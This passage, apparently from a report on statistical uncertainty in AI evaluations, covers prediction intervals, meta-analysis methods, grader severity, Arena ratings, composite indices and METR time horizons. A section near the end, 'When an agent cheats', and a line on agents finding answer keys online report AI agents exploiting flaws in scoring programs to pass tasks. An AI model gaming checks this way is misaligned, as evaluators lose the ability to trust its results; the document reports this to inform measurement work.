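|---|---|
| 72 ± 2.4 | What the average team would get on these items, if the spread between teams were already known |
| 72 ± 3.4 | What the average team would get on these items |
| 72 ± 5.1 | What the average team would get on new items of the same kind |
| 72 ± 8.3 | What the next team will report on these items |

According to *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, readers of pooled medical trials mix up such intervals too, sometimes taking the confidence interval for a measure of how much the trials differ. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 44 Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical evidence) that pooled trials with a random-effects model. None of them correctly described the resulting mean as an average of effects that differ. They treated it as one effect common to all the trials. The equivalent mistake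 here is to say that system A "scores 72", as if all the teams were measuring that one number and their results differed only because of measurement error.

Software for meta-analysis may give a different prediction interval from the same scores. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter introduced the usual version in 2009, in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. It predicts a new study's true effect, not its reported estimate, which also depends on the study's size. Higgins and colleagues thought the reported estimate was mainly of interest to people designing a study. AI evaluation is different because a developer or regulator waiting for an outside test will see only the reported score.

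The standard formula, as *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* sets it out, is

pooled estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

with the number of studies minus two as the degrees of freedom, an ad hoc choice to allow for the uncertainty in tau. For system A this gives ±9.1, which is wider than ±8.3 even though it leaves out the new team's run noise. Mátrai and colleagues find no convincing theoretical basis for subtracting two, and they note that one popular program uses the normal distribution by default. When every team's score is about equally precise, subtracting one is exact for normally distributed scores, so a panel can use the simpler calculation.

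### The pilot's scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes that tested Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 form a panel of three, with a multiplier of 4.30. Their GSM8K scores before the joint debugging were 89.9, 94.8 and 96.4. The mean is 93.7, the standard deviation 3.39 and the standard error 1.96:

93.7 ± 4.30 × 1.96 = 93.7 ± 8.4, or 85.3 to 102.1

The t interval is symmetric, but a mean near the top of the scale has more room below it than above, so the interval can include impossible scores such as 102 percent. In the manual for its software for combining laboratory results, NIST (2020) recommends transforming measurements close to a natural limit. The usual transformation for percentages is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the log-odds scale used in CAISI's regression model.

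The three scores become 2.19, 2.90 and 3.29. On this scale the mean is 2.79 and the standard error 0.323, so the interval is 2.79 ± 1.39, or 1.40 to 4.18. Converting the limits back with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the limit, gives 80.3 and 98.5 percent.

| Benchmark | Mean and t interval | Interval through the logit | Next team's score, through the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before correction | 93.7 ± 8.4 | 80.3 to 98.5 | 50 to 99.6 |
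| GSM8K, after correction | 95.8 ± 2.2 | 93.2 to 97.5 | 89 to 98.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 77.8 ± 11.7 | 64.1 to 87.7 | 47 to 93 |

The transformation makes a big difference for the uncorrected GSM8K scores but changes the SQuAD results by only a couple of points, because the SQuAD scores are further from the limit. It also slightly changes the quantity being estimated. The average of the three uncorrected logits converts back to 94.2 percent, while the average of the scores themselves is 93.7 percent, because averaging before the transformation gives a different result from averaging after it.

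An analyst should choose the scale before seeing the result, because someone who tries more than one could pick the answer they prefer. Hesterberg's *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives an example about blood pressure and heart disease. An ordinary interval for the relative risk runs from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, meaning no difference in risk. The same calculation on the logarithm of the relative risk excludes that possibility.

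Correcting Singapore's score shrinks the GSM8K interval to about a quarter of its former width, with the same number of teams and the same questions. But the institutes compared their three scores before finalizing them, so ±2.2 may be slightly too narrow for teams that work alone.

(These corrected scores also expose a quirk in the Welch–Satterthwaite formula. With an item-sampling error of about 0.55 points, it gives ±1.7 for new items, narrower than the ±2.2 for these items. An extra source of error shouldn't make anyone more certain. A safer method with very small panels is to calculate the two half-widths separately, then square them, add them and take the root. This gives ±2.4 here, and ±5.6 instead of ±5.1 for system A.)

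On SQuAD 2.0 the British and American institutes reported standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3 points, which would give 95 percent intervals of ±0.8 and ±0.6. The interval from the three teams is 15 to 20 times as wide. Some of that width comes from having only three teams. Five teams with the same standard deviation would have given ±5.8, and ten would have given ±3.4. The deliberate differences between the prompts probably also account for some of it. Even so, a fourth institute free to choose its own prompt could plausibly have reported a score far outside all three published ranges.

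Chemists use the term "dark uncertainty" for scatter among laboratories' results that their stated errors can't explain. It can be seen only when several laboratories compare results. NIST advises assuming that some is present, because the standard tests for it often miss it when there are only a few laboratories.

### When some teams are more precise than others

Every calculation so far gives each team equal weight. Random-effects meta-analysis instead weights each score by its precision, and the conventional interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the weighted mean. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) advises against this method when there are few studies, because in many simulations its intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time.

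The Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which Sidik and Jonkman also proposed independently, keeps the weights but takes the width from the scatter of the scores. With weights wₖ = 1/(SEₖ² + τ²), the steps are

q = Σ wₖ(scoreₖ − weighted average)²/(K − 1)

interval = weighted average ± t × √(q/Σwₖ)

where t has K − 1 degrees of freedom. The quantity q compares the observed scatter with what the standard errors and tau predict, and is around 1 when they match. If all the teams have the same standard error, the weights cancel and √(q/Σwₖ) is exactly s/√K. The t interval for system A is therefore already a Hartung–Knapp interval.

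IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, simulated pooled trials of treatments with no average effect, so that 5 percent should have looked significant by chance. When they pooled three equally large trials whose true effects varied, the conventional method gave false positives 6 to 18 percent of the time, and the Hartung–Knapp method about 5 percent. They also reanalysed 689 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews. Of the 315 results that were significant by the conventional method, 79 were not significant by the Hartung–Knapp method.

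The adjustment works less well when the studies differ greatly in precision. With three trials, one of them ten times the size of the others, its error rate reached 10.7 percent. Something similar could happen on a panel where one team runs the test ten times and the others once. This usually won't matter much, because every weight includes tau, and the weights are nearly equal when tau is large compared with run noise.

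Leaving tau out of the weights can make the average badly misleading. Weighting the British and American SQuAD scores only by their stated standard errors gives an average of 79.3 ± 0.5, a very precise figure for two teams whose scores differed by 9.4 points. This weighting violates a principle in NIST's manual that no result should dominate merely because its stated uncertainty is small.

The manual also has an example that allows a check on the simple method. Six national laboratories measured a pollutant in the same sediment, with stated standard errors from 0.29 to 1.03 nanograms per gram. NIST's two main procedures, one of them Bayesian, both gave an interval of 32.0 to 35.2. The plain mean of the six values, with the t multiplier for six values, 2.57, gives 32.1 to 35.2. A third procedure, which averages the laboratories' probability distributions instead of estimating a common mean,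 gave 31.4 to 36.3.

The Hartung–Knapp interval can be too narrow when scores happen to agree closely. Suppose three teams report 72.0, 72.1 and 72.2. The interval is then 72.1 ± 0.25, even if each team's own score would move by 0.9 points from run to run. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, recommend a modified version that never lets q fall below 1. In this example, the margin becomes 4.30 × 0.9/√3, or ±2.2. When they applied the methods to three studies of a gene variant in children with arthritis, the conventional and Hartung–Knapp intervals both excluded "no association", but the modified interval included it.

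Cochrane endorsed Hartung–Knapp in September 2022, according to its *Assessing new methods*. It recommends the method when there are more than two studies and the estimate of tau is above zero, and the conventional interval otherwise. Falling back on the conventional interval suits evaluator panels poorly, since Röver and colleagues point out that a few studies can easily give an estimate of zero when the real differences are substantial. The modified version of Hartung–Knapp is safer for three to five teams. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung-Knapp modification for random-effects meta-analysis*, think the adjustment may be a suitable replacement for the standard method, but they want analysts to report conventional results too, to check how much the findings depend on the choice of method.

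Röver and colleagues describe the case of two teams as effectively unsolved. If the teams report 72 and 74, the mean is 73, the standard error is 1 and the t interval is ±12.7. This interval reflects the uncertainty but is so wide that it is nearly useless. The conventional interval is short enough to be useful, but its error rate was as high as 25 percent in IntHout and colleagues' simulations with two equal trials.

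It helps to have outside information about how much teams usually differ. If twenty earlier pairs of teams on similar evaluations gave a pooled standard deviation of 2.74 points, that estimate has 20 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.09, so the interval for the new pair extends 2.09 × 2.74/√2 = 4.0 points on either side. Bayesian methods use such information more flexibly, through a prior distribution for tau. NIST recommends its Bayesian procedure especially for groups of fewer than ten, but warns that the prior is likely to influence the answer in groups this small.

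### Why resampling three teams fails

The bootstrap seems to avoid these assumptions. A program draws teams at random from the panel, with replacement, until it has a new panel of the same size. It records the new panel's mean score and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of these means.

With three teams, there are only 27 equally likely draws. One contains the lowest-scoring team three times, and another contains the highest-scoring team three times. Each has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7 percent, which is more than the 2.5 percent the method cuts off at each end. The "95 percent interval" therefore always runs from the lowest score to the highest, which for SQuAD is 73.3 to 82.7.

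If scores are as likely to fall above the true mean as below it, such a range misses the mean only when all three scores fall on the same side. This happens 2 × (1/2)³ = 25 percent of the time, so the interval covers the true mean 75 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when using 1.96. More draws don't improve coverage, because the program only resamples the same three scores.

With five teams, the bootstrap interval is better but still too narrow. Hesterberg calculates that for five normally distributed values, an interval of about the bootstrap's width misses on each side 7.7 percent of the time instead of the intended 2.5 percent. He considers it backwards that people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones.

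*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the basic bootstrap is erratic for high scores on fewer than 50 pass-or-fail items, and favors a version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. Adding an imaginary evaluator team in the same way would require deciding what it would have scored.

### A team far from the others

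Guidance for national measurement institutes advises against dropping a score just because it lies well away from the rest. CCQM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013), from the international committee for chemical measurement, tells organisers to check an odd-looking result for errors first. They may correct or remove it only if they can substantiate a mistake or the laboratory withdraws it, even when a statistical test identifies it as an outlier. NIST's manual has the same rule.

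Common outlier tests can detect little in a small panel because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation. In a group of K scores, none can lie more than (K − 1)/√K standard deviations from the mean. That limit is 1.15 for three teams and 1.79 for five, so a rule that rejects scores more than two standard deviations from the mean would never reject a score from a panel of five, even if one team reported zero.

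CCQM suggests more robust tests, and one common version flags any score whose distance from the median is more than twice 1.48 times the median distance. On the uncorrected GSM8K scores, this gives a range of 90.1 to 99.5, so it flags Singapore's 89.9, which did have a fault. But once Singapore's score is corrected to 96.2, the same rule flags the British score of 94.8, in which nobody found a fault, because the other two scores are now so close together.

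Dropping Singapore's original result would have widened the interval from ±8.4 to ±10.2, because only two teams would have remained. Their scores average 95.6. Reading the transcripts and repairing the parser narrowed the interval to ±2.2.

If the search finds no fault, the panel should keep the score and report the result with and without it. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, recommend sensitivity analyses of this sort for any decision that might change the findings. Suppose a sixth team reports 58 for system A and nobody can find a mistake. The result is 69.7 ± 6.5 with all six teams and 72 ± 3.4 without the sixth. Reporting both shows readers that one competent team got a very different answer, which may well be the panel's most useful finding.

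Some statisticians have proposed removing laboratories until the rest form a "consistent subset". Toman and Possolo, in *Model Based Uncertainty Analysis in Inter-Laboratory Studies*, offer a model that keeps every participant. Their approach is better for AI evaluations because the interval is supposed to measure disagreement between competent teams, and removing teams until the rest agree takes that disagreement out of the data.

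### The average score or the best one

A serious objection to all these averages is that many evaluations ask what a system can do at best, for example whether it could carry out a cyberattack. On this view, elicitation errors can only lower a score, because a poor prompt or clumsy scaffold gets less out of the system than it can do, and no amount of skill gets out more. The 68 on system A would then reflect that team's methods, and there would be no reason to let it pull down the 75 that another team obtained.

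Chemists face this problem when they measure arsenic in oyster tissue. Some extraction methods leave part of the arsenic behind, so laboratories that use them report too little. NIST's manual notes that the results then have a longer tail on the low side. If every method leaves some arsenic behind, the average is too low no matter how many laboratories take part.

The objection is right for questions about maximum capability. The SQuAD interval of 77.8 ± 11.7 describes what evaluators of this kind typically find, not the range of scores Llama could reach with good prompting.

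Weak elicitation only lowers scores, but a lenient grader or an agent that finds the answer key online raises them. The highest score may come from one of these problems rather than from the best elicitation, so that team's transcripts need at least as much checking as those of the lowest-scoring team.

The highest score also tends to be a lucky one. Hesterberg lists optimisation among the common causes of bias in statistics, because the best measured result is on average too good when someone picks an option for having it. If five teams used equally good methods, the highest of their scores would on average be 1.16 standard deviations of run noise above the true value. With twenty teams, it would be 1.87 standard deviations above.

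This hardly matters for SQuAD. Even if the stated standard error of 0.4 were all run noise, the highest of three scores would be too high by about 0.3 points, and the American institute led by 5.2 points. The effect is also fairly small for System A, where run noise accounts for about 11 percent of the variance between teams' scores. If the top team repeated its evaluation, it should keep about 89 percent of its 3-point lead over the average and score around 74.7.

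The best score can be much more misleading on an agent test. Vaghasiya and colleagues measured a run-to-run standard deviation of 5.4 points for one agent. If five teams each ran a test with that much variation once, and their methods differed as much as those of system A's teams, the best of the five scores would typically be 7 points above the average. If the winning team repeated its test, its expected score would be only about 1.3 points above the average.

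The remedy is to use the first round only to choose a set-up. The panel picks the most successful one, runs it again several times, and reports the average of the new runs, excluding the original. If the team tuned its prompt on the evaluation items, the new runs should use items the team held back, because reusing the same items would preserve the advantage from tuning. The new score is a fair estimate for that set-up, with an ordinary within-team standard error.

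The highest score is still a lower limit on what the system can do, since another team might later find a better scaffold. We can't calculate a 95 percent upper limit on what the system can do from the panel's scores, and Hesterberg notes that the bootstrap fails altogether for a maximum. The highest score also rises with the number of teams that try. With system A's spread, the best of twenty teams would typically score about 2 points more than the best of five, so anyone who reports a best score should also report how many teams tried.

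## Standard errors in capability ratings

A score of 72 percent is the share of items that a system got right. Many results are instead ratings, which place a system on a constructed scale. A grader may give the system's answers 5 out of 7, it may have a leaderboard rating of 1,526, or an evaluator may report that it can complete tasks that take a person four hours. Ratings usually come with an interval too, but the "±" means something different for each kind of rating, because the calculations differ in what they let vary and what they hold fixed.

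### Marks from graders

Two people who mark the same answers with the same guide often disagree, partly at random and partly in consistent patterns. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two common patterns. Rater severity is a grader's tendency to give lower marks than other graders for the same work, which shifts a system's average mark. Centrality is the avoidance of extreme marks, as when a grader uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. It makes good and bad systems look more alike.

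Large testing organisations train and calibrate their graders, and some research has found few large effects of this kind among them. AI developers often hire graders from crowdsourcing sites or for a single project. These groups may be smaller and less well trained, so a few unusual graders can noticeably influence the results.

The many-facet Rasch model estimates each grader's severity together with the quality of the answers. It resembles the regression that CAISI used for right and wrong answers, with extra terms for the grader:

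log(chance of mark k/chance of mark k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Each answer has a quality, each grader has a severity, and each criterion has a difficulty, since good marks may be harder to earn for accuracy than for coherence. Each grader also has a threshold for each mark k, which describes how reluctant they are to go from k − 1 to k. A grader who avoids extreme marks has widely spaced thresholds, because an answer needs very little quality to get above the lowest mark and a great deal to reach the highest.

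With only two marks, pass and fail, there is a single threshold, which the difficulty term can absorb. If p is the chance of a pass, the model becomes

log(p/(1 − p)) = quality − difficulty − severity

Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers. Grader 1 passes 80 of them and grader 2 passes 60. Their log-odds of passing an answer are 1.39 and 0.41, so grader 2 is more severe by 0.98. If we set the average severity to zero, grader 1 has a severity of −0.49 and grader 2 has a severity of +0.49. Grader 1 then marks system X alone, and grader 2 marks system Y alone.

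| | System X (grader 1) | System Y (grader 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 75 percent | 65 percent |
| Log-odds of a pass | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| Log-odds after removing severity | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| Pass rate from a grader of average severity | 65 percent | 75 percent |

The adjustment reverses the order of the two systems, but the severity gap is itself an estimate. With 100 shared answers, its standard error is about 0.32, and the adjusted difference between the systems is only 0.50, so these data can't establish which system is better. If the graders had marked no answers in common, it would have been impossible to tell whether low scores came from a harsh grader or a weak system. This short version of the model treats all the answers in a set as equally good, while software for the full model gives each answer its own quality.

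Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to human marks of news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models. Fifteen graders had marked the summaries from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Three graders were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe graders also strongly avoided extreme marks.

The ranking of the sources changed after the adjustment, but the reasons are less clear than in the example. In the raw averages, a model trained on reference summaries came second, just ahead of one trained with human feedback. These two also swapped places in a simpler analysis without grader terms, so grader severity can't explain that swap, although adding the terms changed the ranking further. The researchers also fitted the statistical model separately to each source because the joint version had no unique solution. Separate fits may not share a zero point, which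 makes comparisons between sources less reliable.

Differences in raters' severity can account for a large share of the variation in marks. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on planning and teaching English as a second language. When 221 practitioners from 45 countries rated its tasks and marking criteria, stable differences in severity made up 27 to 33 percent of the variance in their ratings. The practitioners did not rate answers from AI systems, and the share could be different for marks given to those.

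The average rating for task authenticity was 4.42 out of 5, with a 95 percent interval of ±0.04. Each practitioner gave about 6.5 ratings, so the ratings are clustered by practitioner. If differences in practitioners' severity account for 30 percent of the variance, the design effect is 1 + 5.5 × 0.3 = 2.7. The interval should then be about 1.6 times as wide, or roughly ±0.07, if it treated all 1,447 ratings as independent. This makes little practical difference because the wider interval is still well above the benchmark's target of 4.0.

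Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the systems' own answers on the 1,000 tasks, one criterion at a time. The 95 percent intervals for nine systems range from ±0.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 85.5 percent, to ±1.4 points for the weakest system. Edgell and colleagues stress that these intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of tasks, not errors by the AI grader or uncertainty about what good teaching is.

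The AI grader's verdict differed from the majority verdict of practitioners on about 8 percent of the 326 criteria used to check it. If such errors go both ways, they largely cancel out over 1,000 tasks. But if the grader passes two too many criteria in every hundred, a system's score rises by roughly two points, almost three times the stated margin for the top system. Running the test three times, as Edgell and colleagues did, doesn't reduce this error.

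The grader also comes from the same model family as the top-ranked system, which could bias scores in that system's favour. Comparing each answer with an expert's reduces this risk, but Edgell and colleagues leave a fuller check to later work.

### How many graders are enough

Averaging over more graders reduces the effect of any one grader's severity. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe simulations at Google Research that used real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. The researchers varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. For each combination, they checked whether the ratings could reliably show a difference between two models that really differed.

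The usual one, three or five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten. Adding items helped more than adding raters when researchers compared a model with the majority verdict, but they needed more raters to measure the range of opinion.

Small groups of raters can miss disagreement. Suppose 30 percent of people would call a comment toxic. Three raters will all give the same verdict 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37 percent of the time, making the comment look uncontroversial. Eleven raters will be unanimous only 2 percent of the time.

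About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters. The simulations used subjective tasks, so a test with clear right answers may need fewer raters. Having ten raters per item is also different from having ten raters in total. If the same three people mark every answer, the scores average over only three people's severity, however many items they mark.

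### Ratings from pairwise votes

Another approach is to show people two answers and ask which is better. If a grader is equally harsh on everything, that harshness then has no effect on the result. Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the best-known public leaderboard of this kind. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote. In late November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

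A rating has no meaning by itself, but the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model wins a vote:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's.

| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7 percent |
| 10 | 51.4 |
| 20 | 52.9 |
| 50 | 57.1 |
| 100 | 64.0 |
| 400 | 90.9 |

The scale comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser:

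new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the chance of winning from the formula above, and K controls how much one match changes a rating. The order of the matches affects the ratings. If two models start at 1,400 with K = 32 and each wins one of two matches, the model that wins the first match ends at 1,398.5 and the model that wins the second ends at 1,401.5.

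In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues tested whether match order affects Elo ratings by reshuffling sets of 1,000 simulated matches. When one model won at least 60 percent of the time, the order hardly mattered. When the models were nearly equal, the order could decide which one finished ahead, especially with a large K-factor. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 different orders made them stable.

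Averaging over orders doesn't remove ordinary sampling error, however. If a model has a 51 percent chance of winning each match, its opponent will win most of the matches in about a quarter of 1,000-match sets. No rating method can rank the two models correctly from those sets.

The Bradley–Terry method uses the same formula as Elo for the chance of winning but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. This suits AI models better than Elo does, because a fixed model doesn't improve between matches as a chess player might. LMArena adopted the method and published its code, which reweights votes to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly and calculates 95 percent intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap.

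The width of these intervals follows almost entirely from the number of votes. Against equally strong opponents, each vote is like a coin toss, and after n votes the log-odds of winning have a standard error of 2/√n. One unit of log-odds is worth 400/ln(10) = 174 rating points, so the 95 percent interval should be about

±1.96 × 174 × 2/√n = ±681/√n

The table compares this estimate with the intervals that Arena published in November 2026. The first two rows come from Arena's separate ratings for one category of prompts, which are based on fewer votes.

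| Votes for the model | Published interval | Estimate from ±681/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | ±25 | ±28 |
| 2,927 | ±12 | ±13 |
| 4,273 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | ±5 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±3 | ±2 |

The close match suggests that the intervals reflect little besides chance variation between independent votes. That alone may make them too narrow, because one visitor can vote many times and those votes may be correlated. If every visitor cast ten votes and the correlation between a visitor's votes were only 0.05, the standard error would be 1.2 times as large.

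Arena also uses the intervals to give each model a best and a worst rank. For the best rank, it places ahead of the model only those whose entire intervals lie above the model's interval. For the worst rank, it places ahead every other model whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's interval. The model in 24th place, rated 1,485 ± 10 from 3,995 votes, could have ranked from 9th to 50th. The model in 21st place, rated 1,487 ± 3 from 132,181 votes, could have ranked from 13th to 31st.

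### What more votes can't fix

More votes give a more precise estimate of what Arena's visitors prefer on the prompts they type. If many visitors favour longer or better-formatted answers regardless of accuracy, more votes from similar people won't remove that bias. LMArena's code can adjust for style and other features, but only those someone has thought to include.

Extra votes can also change what a rating measures. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site had been turning 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and in May 2026 it began counting those votes. The added votes narrowed the intervals, but they also brought in longer, harder prompts and more coding, so the ratings now described a somewhat different mix of tasks.

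The new votes also had two biases. Visitors favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model. These terms can remove the average effect, but the published interval assumes they describe the biases correctly.

The treatment of ties can move a rating by more than its margin of error. In November, the top rating on Arena's leaderboard was 1,526 ± 10 with tied votes included and 1,550 ± 13 without them. Leaving out ties stretches the whole scale, widening the gap between first and hundredth place from 87 points to 113, but barely changes the order near the top. Readers therefore need to know how ties were treated before they can convert a rating gap into a chance of winning.

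If a developer submits several versions of a model and publishes only the highest-rated one, the published rating tends to be too high because it was partly selected for luck, as is the highest score on a panel. With about 4,000 votes per version, the highest-rated of five equally good versions will on average be rated 6 points too high.

No estimate of between-team variation (tau) exists for Arena's ratings because all the votes come through one site with one set of rules, and more votes from that site would not provide one. To estimate tau, other organisations would have to recruit their own voters, collect their own prompts and rate the same models.

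### Composite indices

A composite index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a formula much like CAISI's regression, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

log(p/(1 − p)) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Here p is the share of a benchmark that a model gets right. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, and each model has one capability score. Because the calculation estimates these values together, new data can slightly change the scores of old models. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's results and 142.7 in a later one.

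Epoch AI lists two further values next to each score, apparently the limits of its interval.

| Model | ECI score | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.3 | 141.7 | 150.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 144.2 | 152.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 153.7 | 163.8 |

The upper side of the interval is two to three times as long as the lower side. One likely reason is that benchmarks measure ability less precisely as models approach a perfect score. On a hypothetical benchmark of 200 items with a slope of 0.15, a model that scores 50 percent has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which corresponds to 0.9 points on the index. At 95 percent, the standard error is only 1.5 percentage points, but it corresponds to 2.2 index points because the curve is much flatter there.

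The error also becomes lopsided. If the model's true score on this benchmark were 98 percent instead of 95, its capability would be 6.3 index points higher, but a true score of 92 percent would make it only 3.3 points lower. A nearly solved benchmark therefore places a tighter lower bound than upper bound on a model's capability.

The limits for GPT-5.4 are 10 index points apart, which implies a standard error of about 2.6 if they are 95 percent limits. Item sampling can't account for all of that width, because ten benchmarks like the imaginary one would together give a standard error well below 1 point. The width probably also reflects disagreement between benchmarks. A model may be strong in mathematics and weaker at using tools, and a single capability score can't fit both results.

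Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the width of GPT-5.4's range equals almost nine months of progress at that rate.

The confidence interval for a capability score doesn't cover an error that affects most of the underlying benchmark scores in the same direction. If a model's results come mainly from its developer, who had time to tune the prompts and the scaffold, its scores will be too high on every benchmark. The interval also doesn't cover how the capability score would change if the index included different benchmarks.

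The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of evaluations that the company Artificial Analysis runs itself. For earlier versions of the index, the company estimated a 95 percent confidence interval of less than ±1 percent by repeating the tests more than ten times on certain models. This interval therefore covers only run-to-run variation.

Intervals for new items of the same kind would be wider. If an index averaged ten equally weighted benchmarks, each with an item-sampling error of 2.5 points, item sampling alone would give an interval of ±1.5 points (1.96 × 2.5/√10). The choice of benchmarks and weights adds uncertainty that neither calculation includes. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes its selection, and introduced version 4.3 in September 2026, so scores are comparable only within one version.

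Again, neither index has a between-team estimate. To produce one, two organisations would have to calculate the same index independently, from their own test runs. Comparing the two different indices isn't enough, because they use different benchmarks and scales.

### Time horizons

METR rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, and an agent's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR runs each agent on tasks of very different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

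log(p/(1 − p)) = β × log₂(horizon/task length)

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50 percent. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 0.6, an agent with a horizon of 214 minutes would complete 65 percent of tasks half that long and 35 percent of tasks twice that long.

METR calculates its 95 percent intervals with a bootstrap that resamples groups of related tasks, the tasks within each group, and the agent's attempts at each task. These intervals cover more than most of those above because they include item-sampling error, run-to-run variation and the extra uncertainty from related tasks.

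The intervals are also very wide. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The lower limit is 97 minutes below the estimate and the upper limit 266 minutes above it, so "±" would be misleading. The limits are more even as ratios, at 1.8 times smaller and 2.2 times larger than the estimate. To get an approximate standard error, take logarithms:

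ln(480/117)/(2 × 1.96) = 0.36, and e^0.36 = 1.43

The standard error is a factor of about 1.4. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which corresponds to a standard error factor of 1.6.

A small number of long tasks can produce a wide confidence interval. With 25 independent tasks near the horizon, the success rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If β is 0.6, success falls by about 15 points each time the task length doubles, so an error of 10 points moves the horizon by two thirds of a doubling, or a factor of 1.6.

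The interval for GPT-5 covers about two doublings. In the same table, METR estimated that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, so the interval covers about six months of progress.

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The upper limit of 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview depends heavily on extending the curve to lengths for which METR has few or no tasks, and the bootstrap can't compensate for that gap.

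The human times and the method of analysis are also sources of error. If METR overestimated how long people need for every task by 20 percent, every horizon would be 20 percent too long, and the bootstrap would not reveal the error. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculation, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, so the January figure for GPT-5 may be somewhat high.

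### When an agent cheats

The largest known shift in a time horizon estimate came from a choice about how to score cheating. Some agents cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks their work instead of doing the task. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure because the agent didn't do the work, count it as a success because the result passed the check, or exclude it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it treated cheating. METR does not consider these figures robust.

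The two horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol use different rules about cheating, and the higher is at least 24 times the lower. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview is among the widest, yet its upper limit is only 6.5 times its lower limit. An interval around either GPT-5.6 Sol estimate would show only how much the horizon varies under one of those rules.

Competent teams could choose different rules for counting cheating. A team that wants to know whether the agent can do the work as intended has good reason to count cheating as failure. Tau for this system would include the effects of the cheating rule, the scaffold, the token limit and the human times. No one has estimated how much METR's horizons would vary between teams, and this example suggests that the variation could be larger than the published intervals.

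### Typical errors by kind of rating

Each standard error in the table is the full width of the interval divided by 3.92, with the width measured on a logarithmic scale for time horizons. This treats Epoch's limits as 95 percent limits.

| Rating | Typical interval | Approximate standard error | Errors covered | Main errors left out | Between-team estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks from one AI grader (L2-Bench, 1,000 tasks) | ±0.7 to ±1.4 points | 0.3 to 0.7 points | Choice of tasks | The grader's severity and mistakes | None for this benchmark |
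| Arena text rating | ±3 to ±10 points, and up to ±25 in a category | 1.5 to 5 points, or up to 13 | Chance variation between votes | Who votes, what they ask, how ties count | None |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 3 points below to 6–8 above | 2 to 3 points | Probably disagreement between benchmarks | Choice of benchmarks, bias shared by the scores | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (earlier versions) | Less than ±1 percent | Less than 0.5 percent | Repeated runs on the same items | New items, choice of benchmarks and weights | None |
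| METR time horizon | From about half the estimate to 2–3 times the estimate | A factor of 1.4 to 1.6 | Choice of tasks, related tasks, repeated attempts | Human times, treatment of cheating, scaffold | None |

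## What a difference of a few points shows

Most people read evaluation scores to find out which system is better. If system B scores 75 and system A scores 72, both scores could be off, so the gap of 3 points has a standard error of its own. When the two errors are independent, their variances add:

standard error of the difference = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

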